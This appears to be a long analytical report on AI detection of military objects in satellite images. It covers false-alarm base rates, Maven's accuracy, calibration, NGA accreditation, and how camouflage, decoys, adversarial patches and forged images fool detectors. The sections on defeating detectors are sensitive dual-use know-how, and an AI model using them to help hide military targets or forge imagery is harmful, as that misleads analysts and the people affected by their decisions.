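The block did hinder people who had fewer other sources of satellite images. Journalists had used commercial images to show that a precision weapon hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. Carlos Gonzalez of Bellingcat, an investigative group, explains in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) that without recent images his team has to qualify its findings more heavily. A small state that bought its images from Planet would have been in much the same position as Bellingcat.

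### What governments can order, and what they can ask

Under the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992, a company needs a licence from the US Commerce Department to operate an imaging satellite. The department's 2020 rules let it cite national security or foreign policy to order operators of more capable systems to stop collecting or selling images of an area for a time. This power is known as shutter control. Systems that produce only what foreign sellers already offer face lighter conditions, since restricting them would achieve little. Israel is the only country for which Congress has set a standing limit. American companies may not sell images of it sharper than those available elsewhere. The limit was 2 metres until 2020 and has been 40 centimetres since.

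Washington has tended to use money and persuasion instead. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, it bought exclusive rights to images of the area from Ikonos, then the sharpest commercial satellite. In April 2026 it asked companies to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold of imagery", according to a Planet email reproduced in Free Press Journal's *Eyes in the sky go dark*. Planet described this as a request to all providers, but Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it and that its limits on Middle East images were its own policy. Both companies hold extensive federal contracts, including with the military and intelligence agencies, so they may restrict images with little prompting.

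The US House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole commercial imaging industry, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* report. Kevin O'Connell, who has led the US Office of Space Commerce, objected that China could easily supply images of the same areas.

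In January 2023 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the Chinese company Spacety, which it said had supplied radar images of Ukraine for the Russian mercenary group Wagner. In April 2025 the State Department accused another Chinese company, Chang Guang, of helping Yemen's Houthis to attack American interests. Sanctions make business harder for such companies, but they cannot stop Chinese satellites from taking images.

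American allies can also restrict access to satellite images. Canadian ministers can order an operator to interrupt its service, and a 2007 German law requires sellers of sharp images to check who is requesting images of which place and to refer sensitive requests to the government. Washington can also ask a friendly government to act. Kelevitch reports that by 13 July 2026 the European export-control regime that covers Finland had delayed images of the Gulf of Oman after a formal American diplomatic request. Buying from a European company instead of an American one therefore gives less protection against losing access than buyers may expect, at least when the two governments agree.

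### How much ground have smaller states made up?

Some good evidence supports the view that cheap images and free software narrow the gap between states. Sentinel-2 images are free, as are many pretrained models. Researchers at a university in Ankara trained a small language model to recognise missile sites, and the Missouri search for such sites ran on four graphics processors.

A smaller state also has less to watch. Kaliningrad, the Russian territory on Poland's border, covers about 15,000 square kilometres, a sixth of the land in the Missouri search. Working at the same pace, the experienced reviewers in that experiment would need about seven minutes to check the software's candidates for an area that size. Fixed missile sites are easier to find than launchers that drive into a forest, but Poland's four satellites and a $4 million contract may be enough for much of the task of keeping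 count at known bases next door.

Sharp sensors no longer seem limited to a few states. The Emirates operate radar satellites with 25-centimetre resolution, and anyone with money and permission can order 30-centimetre optical images. This weakens the sensor part of the opposing claim, which is that the gap persists because only a few states have sharp sensors, labels and confirming sources.

Labels are a more serious obstacle. NGA plans to spend about 175 times the value of Poland's contract with SATIM on them. A small service with one set of secrets and one main adversary might avoid some of the classification problems that Pierson describes at American agencies, though no published comparison shows that any has. Zhousidun suggests that open sources suffice for destroyers, which people photograph constantly, but not for a weapon kept indoors.

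Better sources for confirming what an image shows seem to be the advantage that other states would find hardest to buy. Software run in Warsaw may be as reliable as software run in Virginia at detecting that a vehicle park in Belarus has filled up, but neither can distinguish an exercise from an invasion. Companies now sell the locations of radio transmitters, which helps, but the contents of military messages still come from a state's own services or its allies. The American pause in March 2025 also covered that intelligence, so Ukraine lost the images and some of its means of checking them at the same time.

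## How often is the software wrong?

Checking an alert against other sources matters because most alerts about rare objects are wrong, even when the detector is good. The main reason is the low base rate, meaning that the object is present in only a small share of the places the software searches.

### A hundred launchers in a million tiles

Suppose software searches a million square kilometres, about the area of Egypt, in tiles of one square kilometre, and 100 of the tiles contain a missile launcher. The software has a recall of 90%, so it marks 90 of those. Its false-alarm rate is 0.1%, so it also marks about 1,000 of the 999,900 empty tiles. An analyst receives about 1,090 alerts, of which about one in 12 is correct.

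Bayes' rule, which shows how much a piece of evidence should change a probability, gives the same answer:

P(launcher | alert) = P(alert | launcher) × P(launcher) ÷ P(alert)

The vertical bar means "given". P(alert | launcher) is the recall, 0.9, and P(launcher) is the base rate, 0.0001. P(alert) is the sum of 0.9 × 0.0001 for tiles with launchers and 0.001 × 0.9999 for empty tiles, or about 0.00109. P(launcher | alert) is therefore 0.00009 ÷ 0.00109, or about 8%.

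The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds after an alert equal the odds before it multiplied by recall ÷ false-alarm rate, which here is 0.9 ÷ 0.001 = 900. An alert therefore raises the odds of a launcher from 1:9,999 to about 1:11. That is strong evidence, but the odds were so low beforehand that the alert is still probably wrong.

The same detector looks completely different when launchers are common.

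| Tiles that hold a launcher | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% |

A company that tests its detector on pictures, half of which contain launchers, can truthfully report a precision of 99.9%, yet 11 of every 12 alerts will be wrong when a customer runs it over a whole country. Intelligence that narrows the search raises the share of alerts that are correct. If a defector's report rules out all but 10,000 tiles, and those contain all the launchers, precision rises from 8% to 90% without any change to the software.

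A false-alarm rate also means little without the size of the tile. If the program divided the same country into squares 100 metres across, it would check 100 million of them, and a rate of 0.1% would produce 100,000 false alerts instead of 1,000. False alarms per square kilometre are a fairer measure. The detector in the example makes one per 1,000 square kilometres. The first Missouri search for missile sites produced about 23 wrong candidates per 1,000 square kilometres, and the best later version that kept every site produced about 0.4. The example is therefore within a realistic range for a large, fixed site, but probably optimistic for a single vehicle.

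### A second look at the same places

One remedy is to photograph every marked tile again and keep only the alerts that recur. If the detector's errors on the two images were independent, 81 of the 90 correct alerts (90%) and one of the 1,000 false ones (0.1%) would recur, so nearly every remaining alert would be correct.

Errors are seldom independent, because whatever caused the false alert is usually still there. Suppose the detector misclassifies a pipe section on a trailer as a launcher. A day later the trailer hasn't moved, and the unchanged network receives nearly the same pixels. Most optical satellites also pass over a site at about the same local time on each visit, so the shadows are similar too. If half the false alarms recur, 81 correct alerts and 500 false ones remain.

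| Which alerts the analyst keeps | Correct | False | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts from one look | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Those on both of two looks, independent errors | 81 | 1 | 99% |
| Those on both of two looks, half the false alarms recur | 81 | 500 | 14% |
| Those on all three looks, the same half recur | 73 | 500 | 13% |

A third look makes the results slightly worse, because the false alarms that could disappear have already gone and each extra look misses some real launchers. If errors are independent, a second alert multiplies the odds that the object is a real launcher by another 900. If half the false alarms recur, it multiplies them by only 1.8 (0.9 ÷ 0.5). For half the alerts that survive two looks to be real launchers, no more than about 8% of false alarms could recur.

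The half in this example is an assumption, and the true share probably varies a great deal with the object and the terrain. The 81 is also a high estimate, because it assumes every launcher stays parked between the looks. If half of them drive off, only about 40 correct alerts remain, along with the false alerts from trailers.

A different kind of evidence helps far more than another look at the same kind. Suppose a radar detector has a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, ten times the optical detector's. On the 1,090 marked tiles, it would keep 63 launchers and 10 false alerts, so 86% of the remaining alerts would be correct. This works only to the extent that the two detectors make different mistakes, and a long metal trailer might produce a false alert on both.

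ISS Tracker reports that NGA is developing models that take in optical, radar and infrared images together with text reports. Combining them should raise accuracy, but a model that gives a single answer can hide disagreements between its inputs. An analyst would want to know if the optical image suggested a launcher and the radar image did not.

Operators can also list the places that have caused false alarms and suppress any alerts from them. That would remove most of the 500 after one round of checking. But the software would then miss a real launcher parked in one of those places.

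### Maven's published accuracy

According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In adverse conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. Air Force Times repeated these figures in March 2026.

"Correctly identify" could mean the share of real objects that the software found (its recall), or the share of found objects that it named correctly. Neither measure covers false alarms on empty ground, so using the figures in Bayes' rule requires guessing the false-alarm rate. If 60% is the recall and the false-alarm rate is again 0.1%, the search for 100 launchers gives 60 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones, so about one alert in 18 is correct. With a recall of 84%, it would be about one in 13. For rare objects, the 24-point gap between people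 and software matters much less than the false-alarm rate, which is missing from the reported data. Air Force Times also doesn't give the number of images or say how long the analysts had to look.

The figures are almost three years old, and engineers have had time to retrain the models on far more data. No newer accuracy figure for Maven appears to be public, and Markham (2026) gave Congress no error rate in his March testimony. In his May 2025 speech, Whitworth, then the director, said that nothing in targeting was more vital than distinguishing combatants from non-combatants. He also said that the best measure of a year's progress was how quickly the models ran.

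There are legitimate reasons to keep test results private, since an enemy who knew that a detector failed in fog would move in fog. Mark Munsell, formerly NGA's chief AI officer, suggested a more general reason in *From Action Plan to Mission Impact*, a podcast from the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, an American association. He said that developers of valuable proprietary models would want to keep their results private, especially if they were very bad or very good. But because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether Maven has improved greatly or barely changed.

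A more recent figure comes from a user of a different system. Ihor Matviyuk, director of Aero Center, a Ukrainian maker of semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times in the same article that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. Drones fly much lower than satellites and work close to the front, so his estimate can't be used as Maven's recall. It is somewhat more credible because it goes against his commercial interest in automatic targeting.

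OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) retells a success from the Bloomberg report. On a summer evening in 2020, at the headquarters of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a program scanned satellite images and suggested a target. Soldiers confirmed that it was a decommissioned tank, and the system then sent a message to a rocket launcher. This shows that the chain of steps worked, but it is weak evidence about errors, because the exercise presumably included the tank as a target and so had a base rate far higher than one in 10,000.

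### "Confidently wrong"

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recogniser. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program worked well on data like its training data, which came from a sensor looking at an angle for a single surface-to-surface missile. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down for several missiles. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its own scores implied 90%. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

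The story has circulated widely and been slightly exaggerated. Air Force Times wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but Defense One describes a test with a second sensor and mentions no use in the field. The evidence is one official's spoken account of one experiment, with an approximate score and no count of images. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody can tell from the account which change lowered the score.

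Even so, the result is believable. A missile seen from the side is a long shape with visible fins and wheels, but from above it is a thin bright strip. A network trained to recognise the side view is unlikely to recognise the strip, and nothing in its training would lower its score for such an image. Simpson did not think the Air Force should give up on such software. Four years of progress since then make the 25% a poor guide to current models, but the gap between score and accuracy is a more lasting problem.

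### New places, seasons and sensors

Domain shift is the engineering term for the loss of accuracy when images differ from those used in training. A detector learns whatever features separate the labelled examples, and some of these, such as shadows, depend on the conditions in which the image was taken. At noon at the latitude of Kyiv, a launcher 3 metres high casts a shadow about 10 metres long in late December and 1.5 metres long in late June. At 30-centimetre resolution, these shadows are roughly 34 and 5 pixels long. A network trained only on summer images may never have processed a launcher whose shadow was as long as the vehicle.

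Clean public measurements for weapons are scarce, but several results give a sense of the scale.

- **New places.** When researchers tested a network on radar images of vehicles in new places, the unfamiliar background accounted for about eight points of its error. The F1 score of Kitware's construction software varied from 0 to 71% between regions, so its average would badly mislead someone who used it in the worst one.
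- **Weather.** The Pentagon figures for Maven imply that bad conditions cut its accuracy at least by half, from about 60% to under 30%.
- **Image quality.** In the ship-detection tests of *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI*, blur alone lowered the best detector's average precision from about 41 to 33 out of 100 at 1-metre resolution.

The researchers retrained each detector for every level of image quality, so the drop in the ship figures reflects only the detail that blur destroyed. A detector in service that was trained on sharp images and then run on blurred ones would probably lose more accuracy. One detector scored about 26 at one noise level and about 30 at a noisier one, presumably by chance, so a three-point drop measured once after a change of region or season could easily be luck.

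Running the software aboard a satellite can also cause a shift in the data. Before an ordinary satellite image reaches a customer, ground stations correct its geometry and brightness, resample it to a regular grid and often sharpen it. A program aboard the satellite may have to work on raw data without some of those steps. Pierson argues that processing in orbit should be a strategic requirement because it shortens delays and still works when the link to the ground fails. If agencies follow her advice, they will have to train and test detectors on raw images, since good results on processed images wouldn't carry over to raw ones.

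Pierson warns that models trained on a fixed set of images can quickly become obsolete as an adversary modifies its vehicles. She is more optimistic about newer pretrained models, which she writes can generalise across sensors and environments with fewer labels. That is plausible, since such models are first trained on far more varied images, but she cites an essay and a Pentagon strategy document rather than test results.

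The most direct fix is to retrain the software on local images. In his 2025 speech Whitworth described an NGA system called GAMBLER, which lets units in the field build a new model for their own needs in hours or days instead of months. NGA has taken it to several army exercises. Fast retraining deals with unfamiliar terrain, but a model put to use within a day has had little testing. When developers have too few pictures of a weapon, they also use synthetic images, which a computer makes from real ones. These can supply the missing angles, but the network may learn to recognise something found only in the artificial pictures.

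An operator can often notice a shift before anyone has labelled the new images. If a detector that usually flags one tile in 1,000 starts flagging one in 100 after the first snow, either a mobilisation has begun or the snow is causing false alarms. Checking twenty randomly chosen alerts would usually show which.

### Is a score of 0.9 right nine times in ten?

A detector is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 marks with a score of 0.9 are correct. Testers measure this by grouping marks with similar scores and counting how many in each group are correct. These invented counts describe an overconfident detector.

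| Average score | Marks | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| 0.75 | 300 | 165 | 55% |
| 0.55 | 500 | 225 | 45% |

The gaps are 20, 20 and 10 points. Weighting each by its share of the marks gives 0.2 × 20 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 points, which researchers call the expected calibration error. Simpson's recogniser had a claimed accuracy of 90% and an actual accuracy of 25%, a gap of about 65 points. Its scores implied odds of 9 to 1 that a mark was right, but the true odds were 1 to 3, so a commander who believed the scores would have overestimated the odds by a factor of 27.

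Engineers can often correct an overconfident detector without retraining it. A common method, temperature scaling, takes the logarithm of each score's odds, divides it by a fixed number and converts the result back to a score. For example, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which have a logarithm of about 2.2. Dividing by 2 gives 1.1, which corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, so the score becomes 0.75. Engineers choose the divisor that makes the scores best fit a set of labelled images kept out of training.

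This would not have fixed the Air Force program. Dividing by a positive number cannot bring a score from above 0.5 to below it, and the right value was 0.25. A correction that also subtracts a constant could reach 0.25. But calibration, like accuracy, holds only for images similar to those used to measure it, so engineers would need labelled images from the new sensor to choose the constant.

Calibration also holds only for one base rate. Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the tiles hold launchers, so a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a tile holds one. In the million-tile search, the starting odds are 1 to 9,999 instead of even, so the same score means odds of 9 to 9,999. About one in 1,100 tiles with that score would hold a launcher. Something similar happened in the Missouri search, where every candidate scored at least 99% but only about 0.7%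 were real missile sites.

An analyst who receives a score needs to know which images and which base rate it refers to. A simple record might be more useful than the score, such as "of the last 200 alerts of this kind in this region, 16 were right." A few checks are enough to expose gross overconfidence. Suppose a detector is said to be right 90% of the time, but only 10 of 20 randomly chosen alerts turn out to be correct. If the 90% figure were true, the chance of a result that bad would be less than one in 100,000. Checking each alert is difficult, though, because the people who dismiss an alert may never find out whether they were right.

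### What NGA accreditation checks

On 30 August 2024 Whitworth announced a pilot programme, Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM), to accredit detectors and other models, including generative ones. According to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024), he told reporters that a wrong identification might mean "some sort of an apology on behalf of our nation". Breaking Defense's *NGA slates $700M for AI data labeling; launches standard model push* (2024) reports that he said telling combatants from non-combatants was among the hardest tasks in targeting, and that the same precision was essential for warning, where analysts have to recognise a departure from the baseline.

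Accreditation reviewers examine the "methodology and robustness" of a programme's development and test procedures, according to NGA (2024). They could therefore catch common flaws such as the one in the standard radar test, where the same vehicles appear in the training and test images. MeriTalk reports that NGA has since written formal evaluation criteria and a standard model card, a document that describes a model. NGA's public descriptions include no pass mark, no maximum false-alarm rate and no list of places or seasons in which a model must work.

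By May 2025 NGA had accredited two models, one used by NGA Maven and the other developed by a partner in the intelligence community. In spring 2026 it opened accreditation to companies, and SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) reports that the campaign ran until 21 July. Markham told the same conference that NGA had neither the time nor the expertise to build the most advanced models from scratch, so it needs a way to judge other people's. ISS Tracker describes a 90-day process and notes that accredited models count as vetted for operational use, which could help their makers win contracts.

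By Whitworth's account, accreditation deals mainly with a model's quality, which is less than "vetted" suggests. Federal News Network (2024) quotes him saying that the programme was not necessarily addressing autonomy, meaning how far software may act without a person: "We're addressing just the quality of the model." Munsell lists three things that must be acceptable before an organisation should use a model: its measured quality, its fitness for a particular job, and the harm that would follow if it failed at that job. A detector that counts aircraft reliably on known airfields could pass on quality and still be useless for finding one launcher in a million tiles. One of the podcast's hosts compared this with the way regulators approve medicines for particular uses, and Munsell agreed.

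The omission of autonomy matters because one of NGA's listed objectives is to deliver computer-vision models to the armed services "for use on autonomous systems", where a false alert might lead directly to an action. A separate review could cover that use, but an accreditation certificate wouldn't show that one had taken place.

It is also unclear whether a model needs new accreditation each time it changes. Whitworth wanted accreditation to be quick and repeatable, unlike the burdensome security approvals that government software usually needs. Since reviewers assess a team's procedures, one accreditation might cover successive versions made in the same way. That would suit models that need constant retraining, but only the team's own tests would check the accuracy of each new version.

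### Good enough to sort, not to prove

An alert from the detector in the launcher example would be a very poor basis for firing a missile, but the detector would save analysts a lot of work. An analyst who spent one minute on each tile would need about 16,700 hours to search the whole region, or roughly nine years of full-time work. Checking only the 1,090 alerts would take about 18 hours, and those alerts would include 90 of the 100 launchers. About one in 12 of the flagged tiles would contain a launcher, compared with one in 10,000 across the region.

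Whether an 8% chance justifies an action depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Acting on an alert is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, where p is the probability that the alert is right, B is the benefit of acting if it is, and C is the harm of acting if it isn't. This means p has to be greater than C ÷ (B + C). If finding a launcher is worth a thousand wasted minutes of an analyst's time, a one-minute look is worthwhile whenever p is above about 0.1%, which 8% easily exceeds. If striking the wrong object is 99 times as bad as letting a launcher go, p has to exceed 99%, so an 8% chance is far too low to justify a strike.

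NGA's leaders usually describe detectors as sorting tools. Bredenkamp told Congress that detections let analysts "rapidly triage" imagery, and NGA's web page describes them as tip-offs and alerts.

Software can be worth using to search images even when it is much less accurate than people. Take the old Maven figures as recall, 60% for software and 84% for analysts, and suppose that analysts have time to open only a tenth of the images. If they chose images at random, they would find about 8% of the objects, while software that examined every image would find 60%. Analysts who chose by experience would find more than the software only if their images contained more than about 71% of the objects, because 84% of 71% is 60%. They may well manage that at familiar bases, but almost certainly not across a million square kilometres of unfamiliar country. The best arrangement is probably for analysts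 to keep searching the images they would have chosen anyway and to use the software on the rest.

A detector's failure to find something is also poor proof that it is absent. With a recall of 90% and independent errors, the chance that a single search finds all 100 launchers is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. An analyst who combined three searches and kept every alert from each would have about a 90% chance of finding them all, but would have more false alarms to check. This assumes that errors are also independent between searches. If the detector misses a launcher because its developers had no pictures of that variant, it will probably miss it in all three.

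## What stays hidden, and what can deceive the software?

Even a detector that found every visible launcher in every picture would miss some launchers on the ground. Perhaps no satellite photographed the place in time, or a roof or hillside hid the launcher from the camera. The crew may have disguised it, or someone may have altered the image before it reached an analyst. More training can help a detector recognize disguised launchers, but not find launchers that no satellite photographed.

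### Waiting for cloud, and for the satellite to pass

Clouds cover about 55% of the world's land at any moment, according to measurements from NASA satellites. If each day's weather were independent of the last, a site with that much cloud would have about a 5% chance of going five days without a clear view. Cloudy days tend to cluster, so long gaps are more common than that. Suppose that 80% of winter days at a northern European base are cloudy. If the days were independent, the chance of a week without a clear view would be 21%. If nine in ten cloudy days are followed by another, the chance is 43%.

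An army can wait for a cloudy week before it moves. Engineers also have to make the software record a cloudy picture as a missed observation, because a detector marks no tanks whether the picture shows cloud or an empty field.

Even under clear skies, satellites miss what happens between images. Suppose a launcher leaves its garage for two hours at a random time of day. One image a day has an 8% chance of catching it outside. Six images taken four hours apart have a 50% chance, and it takes twelve, two hours apart, to be certain. Optical satellites can't keep to that schedule because half of it falls in darkness and most of them pass overhead at about the same local time each day. If a unit moves its trucks only at night, an optical archive will never show them on the road.

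Crews can predict when satellites will pass overhead. The US military publishes the orbits of most satellites, and amateurs track many of the secret ones. A satellite 500 kilometres up that can tilt its camera by 30 degrees can photograph sites within about 290 kilometres of its track, and each site stays in range for less than 90 seconds. Hiding from four such satellites means covering up about three times a day. If 200 of them were spread evenly around the Earth, one would come within range about every ten minutes. It might be photographing something else, but crews couldn't know that. Large fleets therefore do more than better software to stop crews from hiding between passes.

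### Roofs, tunnels and what radar adds

Radar fills many of these gaps. A radar satellite can image the base through cloud and at night. Its pulses also pass through thin, dry fabric, so a metal vehicle under an ordinary tent may still show up.

Radar can't reveal what is under a concrete or metal roof. Most commercial radar satellites use waves about 3 centimetres long, which scatter off leaves, so trucks parked in dense woodland usually stay hidden. Longer waves get through leaves better but generally produce coarser images.

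Hills also distort radar images. If the satellite looks down at 35 degrees from the vertical, any slope steeper than 35 degrees that faces it folds over on itself in the image, because the echo from the top arrives before the echo from the bottom. This is called layover. Slopes steeper than 55 degrees that face away return no echo and look black. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists layover, speckle, obstructions and jamming among the conditions that recognition software must withstand.

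Moving vehicles appear in the wrong place in radar images. The satellite builds up the picture as it travels, and a truck's motion changes its echoes in the same way a different position would. A truck driving at 30 kilometres an hour straight towards the satellite's track can appear roughly 400 metres from its road, usually as a smear.

Neither kind of image shows the inside of a tunnel, but digging one is hard to conceal. A tunnel 5 metres high, 5 metres wide and a kilometre long produces 25,000 cubic metres of rock, which expands to about 37,500 when broken. Piled 3 metres deep, it would cover 12,500 square metres, or about 1,400 of Planet's 3-metre pixels. An archive can therefore often show when the digging began and roughly how much rock came out. Comparing radar echoes from different dates can also show that the ground has sunk by a centimetre or less, although mining and pumping groundwater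 can also make it sink. Once the tunnel is finished, satellites can watch only the entrances, and their images don't show what a closed lorry is carrying.

A government can issue orders, change codes, load a missile inside a shelter or break into an enemy's computers without any of it showing in satellite images. To detect these preparations, analysts depend on intercepted messages or human sources.

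### Dummy launchers and tyres on bombers

In August 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Ukraine's wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles, a figure that came from Ukrainian officials. Russian drone crews had mistaken the copies for real launchers. Satellite images show even less detail than a drone's camera. In a 30-centimetre image a tank covers about 23 by 12 pixels, and a full-size copy with the right outline, colour and shadow can look nearly the same.

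Russia has also altered real equipment. Satellite images from 2023 showed car tyres laid across the wings of bombers at a Russian air base. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to identify a plane. The British defence ministry reported in August 2022 that Russian forces had put pyramid-shaped reflectors in the river beside a damaged bridge near Kherson, probably to hide the bridge in radar images. ynet (2026), an Israeli news site, listed dummy targets among the methods of deception in the war between Israel, the United States and Iran.

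By June 2026 Russian crews were painting vehicles in bold stripes to confuse the software on Ukrainian drones. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), the lab's Todd Humphreys said the paint makes vehicles look unlike the pictures used to train the software, which is a deliberate domain shift. He expected any one paint scheme to have "a brief shelf life", because engineers can retrain the software on pictures of striped vehicles. They would need thousands of pictures, though, so the first vehicles painted in a new scheme have an advantage.

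Accounts differ on how well software copes with disguise. Ukraine's defence ministry told Ukrainska Pravda (*Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics*, 2026) that its drone software can tell decoys from real Russian equipment. The software does this by shape, surface texture and heat, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* says such software counters decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but only if engineers keep supplying it with new battlefield data.

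Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, was much less positive in March 2026, saying that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. Both accounts could be right, since software may reject a plywood launcher once the drone's camera is close to it and still fail to notice a truck under a net. Matviyuk also told Military Times, in the report that Air Force Times carried, that autonomous targeting works well in "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged", so his low figure applies to a front line where both sides have had years to practise hiding.

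Satellite images contain fewer clues than drone images. Texture largely disappears at 30 centimetres per pixel, and commercial heat images from orbit have had pixels several metres wide, so an analyst can't count on the signs that the ministry described.

### Patterns that lower a detector's score

Researchers have also tested printed patterns designed to confuse detectors. A computer keeps the detector's weights fixed and adjusts the colours of a pattern until the detector gives a low score to the vehicle beneath the pattern.

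*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports some of the largest effects outdoors. Woo and Lee designed patterns against a detector they had full access to, and first tested them by pasting them into images. The detector's average precision was 56 out of 100 with no pattern, 6 with a designed pattern on the vehicle's roof, and 20 with a random pattern of the same size, so most of the drop came from simply covering the roof.

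They then printed the patterns on paper, put them on or around three real cars, and took more than 7,000 frames from about 40 and 60 metres up. In a side street, the detector's scores for cars with a patterned roof averaged 20% to 34% of their usual level. In a car park they ranged from 21% to 75%. Strips laid on the ground around the car had worked best in computer tests but did worse outdoors. The detector misses a car only if its score falls below the threshold the operator has set. A car that normally scores 0.9 would score about 0.2 if reduced to 20% of its usual level, which is below most thresholds, but about 0.7 if reduced to 75%, which many operators would still accept.

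Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) found a much smaller effect in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They restricted their patterns to colours their printer could reproduce and compared each one with an ordinary decal of the same size. Against four detectors in simulation, their patterns did at most 2.6 percentage points better than the ordinary decals. One pattern did better against a program that outlines vehicles instead of drawing boxes around them, but its success rate fell from 69% at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 4% at 50 to 63 metres.

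The team also photographed two toy-sized metal vehicles with and without the printed decal, from distances that matched those heights to scale. The decal defeated the detector in none of the 21 pairs within the simulated range. This sample is too small to rule out the simulated success rate of 12%, since even a 13% rate would produce 21 straight failures about one time in twenty.

The camera's height matters because a pattern works only if the camera can record it. The sheets on Woo and Lee's car roofs measured about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, or about 4 by 3 pixels in a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, so nearly all of the design would be lost. The evidence that printed patterns can hide a vehicle from a satellite is therefore weak, although a pattern painted across a ship's deck or a warehouse roof would cover far more pixels.

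A pattern can also give away the vehicle it is meant to hide. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) pasted 24 patterns onto vehicles in drone images, and the vehicle detector's F1 fell from 0.55 to an average of 0.38. He then trained a second detector to find the patterns. Its F1 averaged 0.68, so the disguise was on average easier to find than an undisguised vehicle. But two black-and-white patterns lowered vehicle detection, and the second detector scored only about 0.12 on each. Van Etten suspected that they differed too much from the mostly coloured patterns in its training data. A defender who uses this method has to keep collecting examples of new patterns, just as Ukrainian engineers have to collect pictures of new paint.

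### Images of things that never happened

Adding a false object to an image can be cheaper than building a dummy. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) considers a force that tries to mislead an opponent by generating images of rocket launchers at chosen locations, without deploying any. Confirmed forgeries so far have mostly appeared on social media and mostly exaggerated damage.

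Early in the 2026 Iran war, the *Tehran Times*, an English-language newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted before-and-after satellite images that it said showed an American radar destroyed in Qatar. DW's *Fact check* (2026) matched the "before" image to a Google Earth picture of an American naval base in Bahrain, dated 10 February 2025. In the "after" image, buildings had changed shape, but researchers told Agence France-Presse that the cars were exactly where they had been in the old picture (Taipei Times, 2026). The "after" image was forged, but Iran really had attacked the Bahrain base, and genuine images showed damage there.

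Other fakes from the war failed for different reasons:

- A picture of burning oil fields in Qatar still carried the visible watermark of Google's Gemini. DW also ran it through a forensic program, which rated it as probably generated with 73% confidence, but DW cautioned that such programs produce false positives.
- An account posing as the Chinese satellite-analysis company MizarVision posted a refinery with repeated plumes of smoke, all at nearly the same stage. The real company does not post on X.
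- A picture supposedly showed that American and Israeli jets had bombed an aircraft painted on the ground as a decoy. Its printed coordinates were gibberish, and Agence France-Presse found SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add.

A more careful forger would avoid these crude mistakes, so the list shows how people catch careless fakes but not how many good ones went unnoticed.

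An unedited image can be false evidence if it is presented with the wrong date or description, and forensic software would correctly pass it as genuine. After the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a report used an image to claim that Pakistan had hit a Su-30 fighter at India's Adampur air base. The analyst Damien Symon showed that the picture was taken in March, before the fighting, and was of a MiG-29 undergoing routine maintenance, according to The Week's *Fact check* (2025).

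Tests suggest that the forensic software has the same weakness as other detectors. Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDD*, assembled 8,500 real overhead images and 9,910 fakes at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The fakes include wholly generated images from eight programs and real images with parts pasted in or replaced. Some tests use real images from sources, or fakes from programs, that were absent from the training data. Detectors trained on older collections, two of which contain a million images or more, did much worse on the new set. Arndt and colleagues conclude that those detectors had learned the quirks of particular collections. Detectors trained on the new set, which is smaller but more varied, generalized better to other collections.

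*Deepfake Geography* (2025) describes a forgery detector trained on two of the older collections, so its results on them are a poor guide to how it would handle this year's fakes. Many older collections also contain only wholly generated images. Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* that such images can't be used to test whether a program can find the altered part of an otherwise genuine picture. An analyst would need that ability to catch six launchers added to a real airfield.

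*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which American intelligence analysts became better at telling real images from generated ones after a half-hour lesson. The pictures came from ordinary photography, however, and most people have much more practice with faces and rooms than with airfields seen from above.

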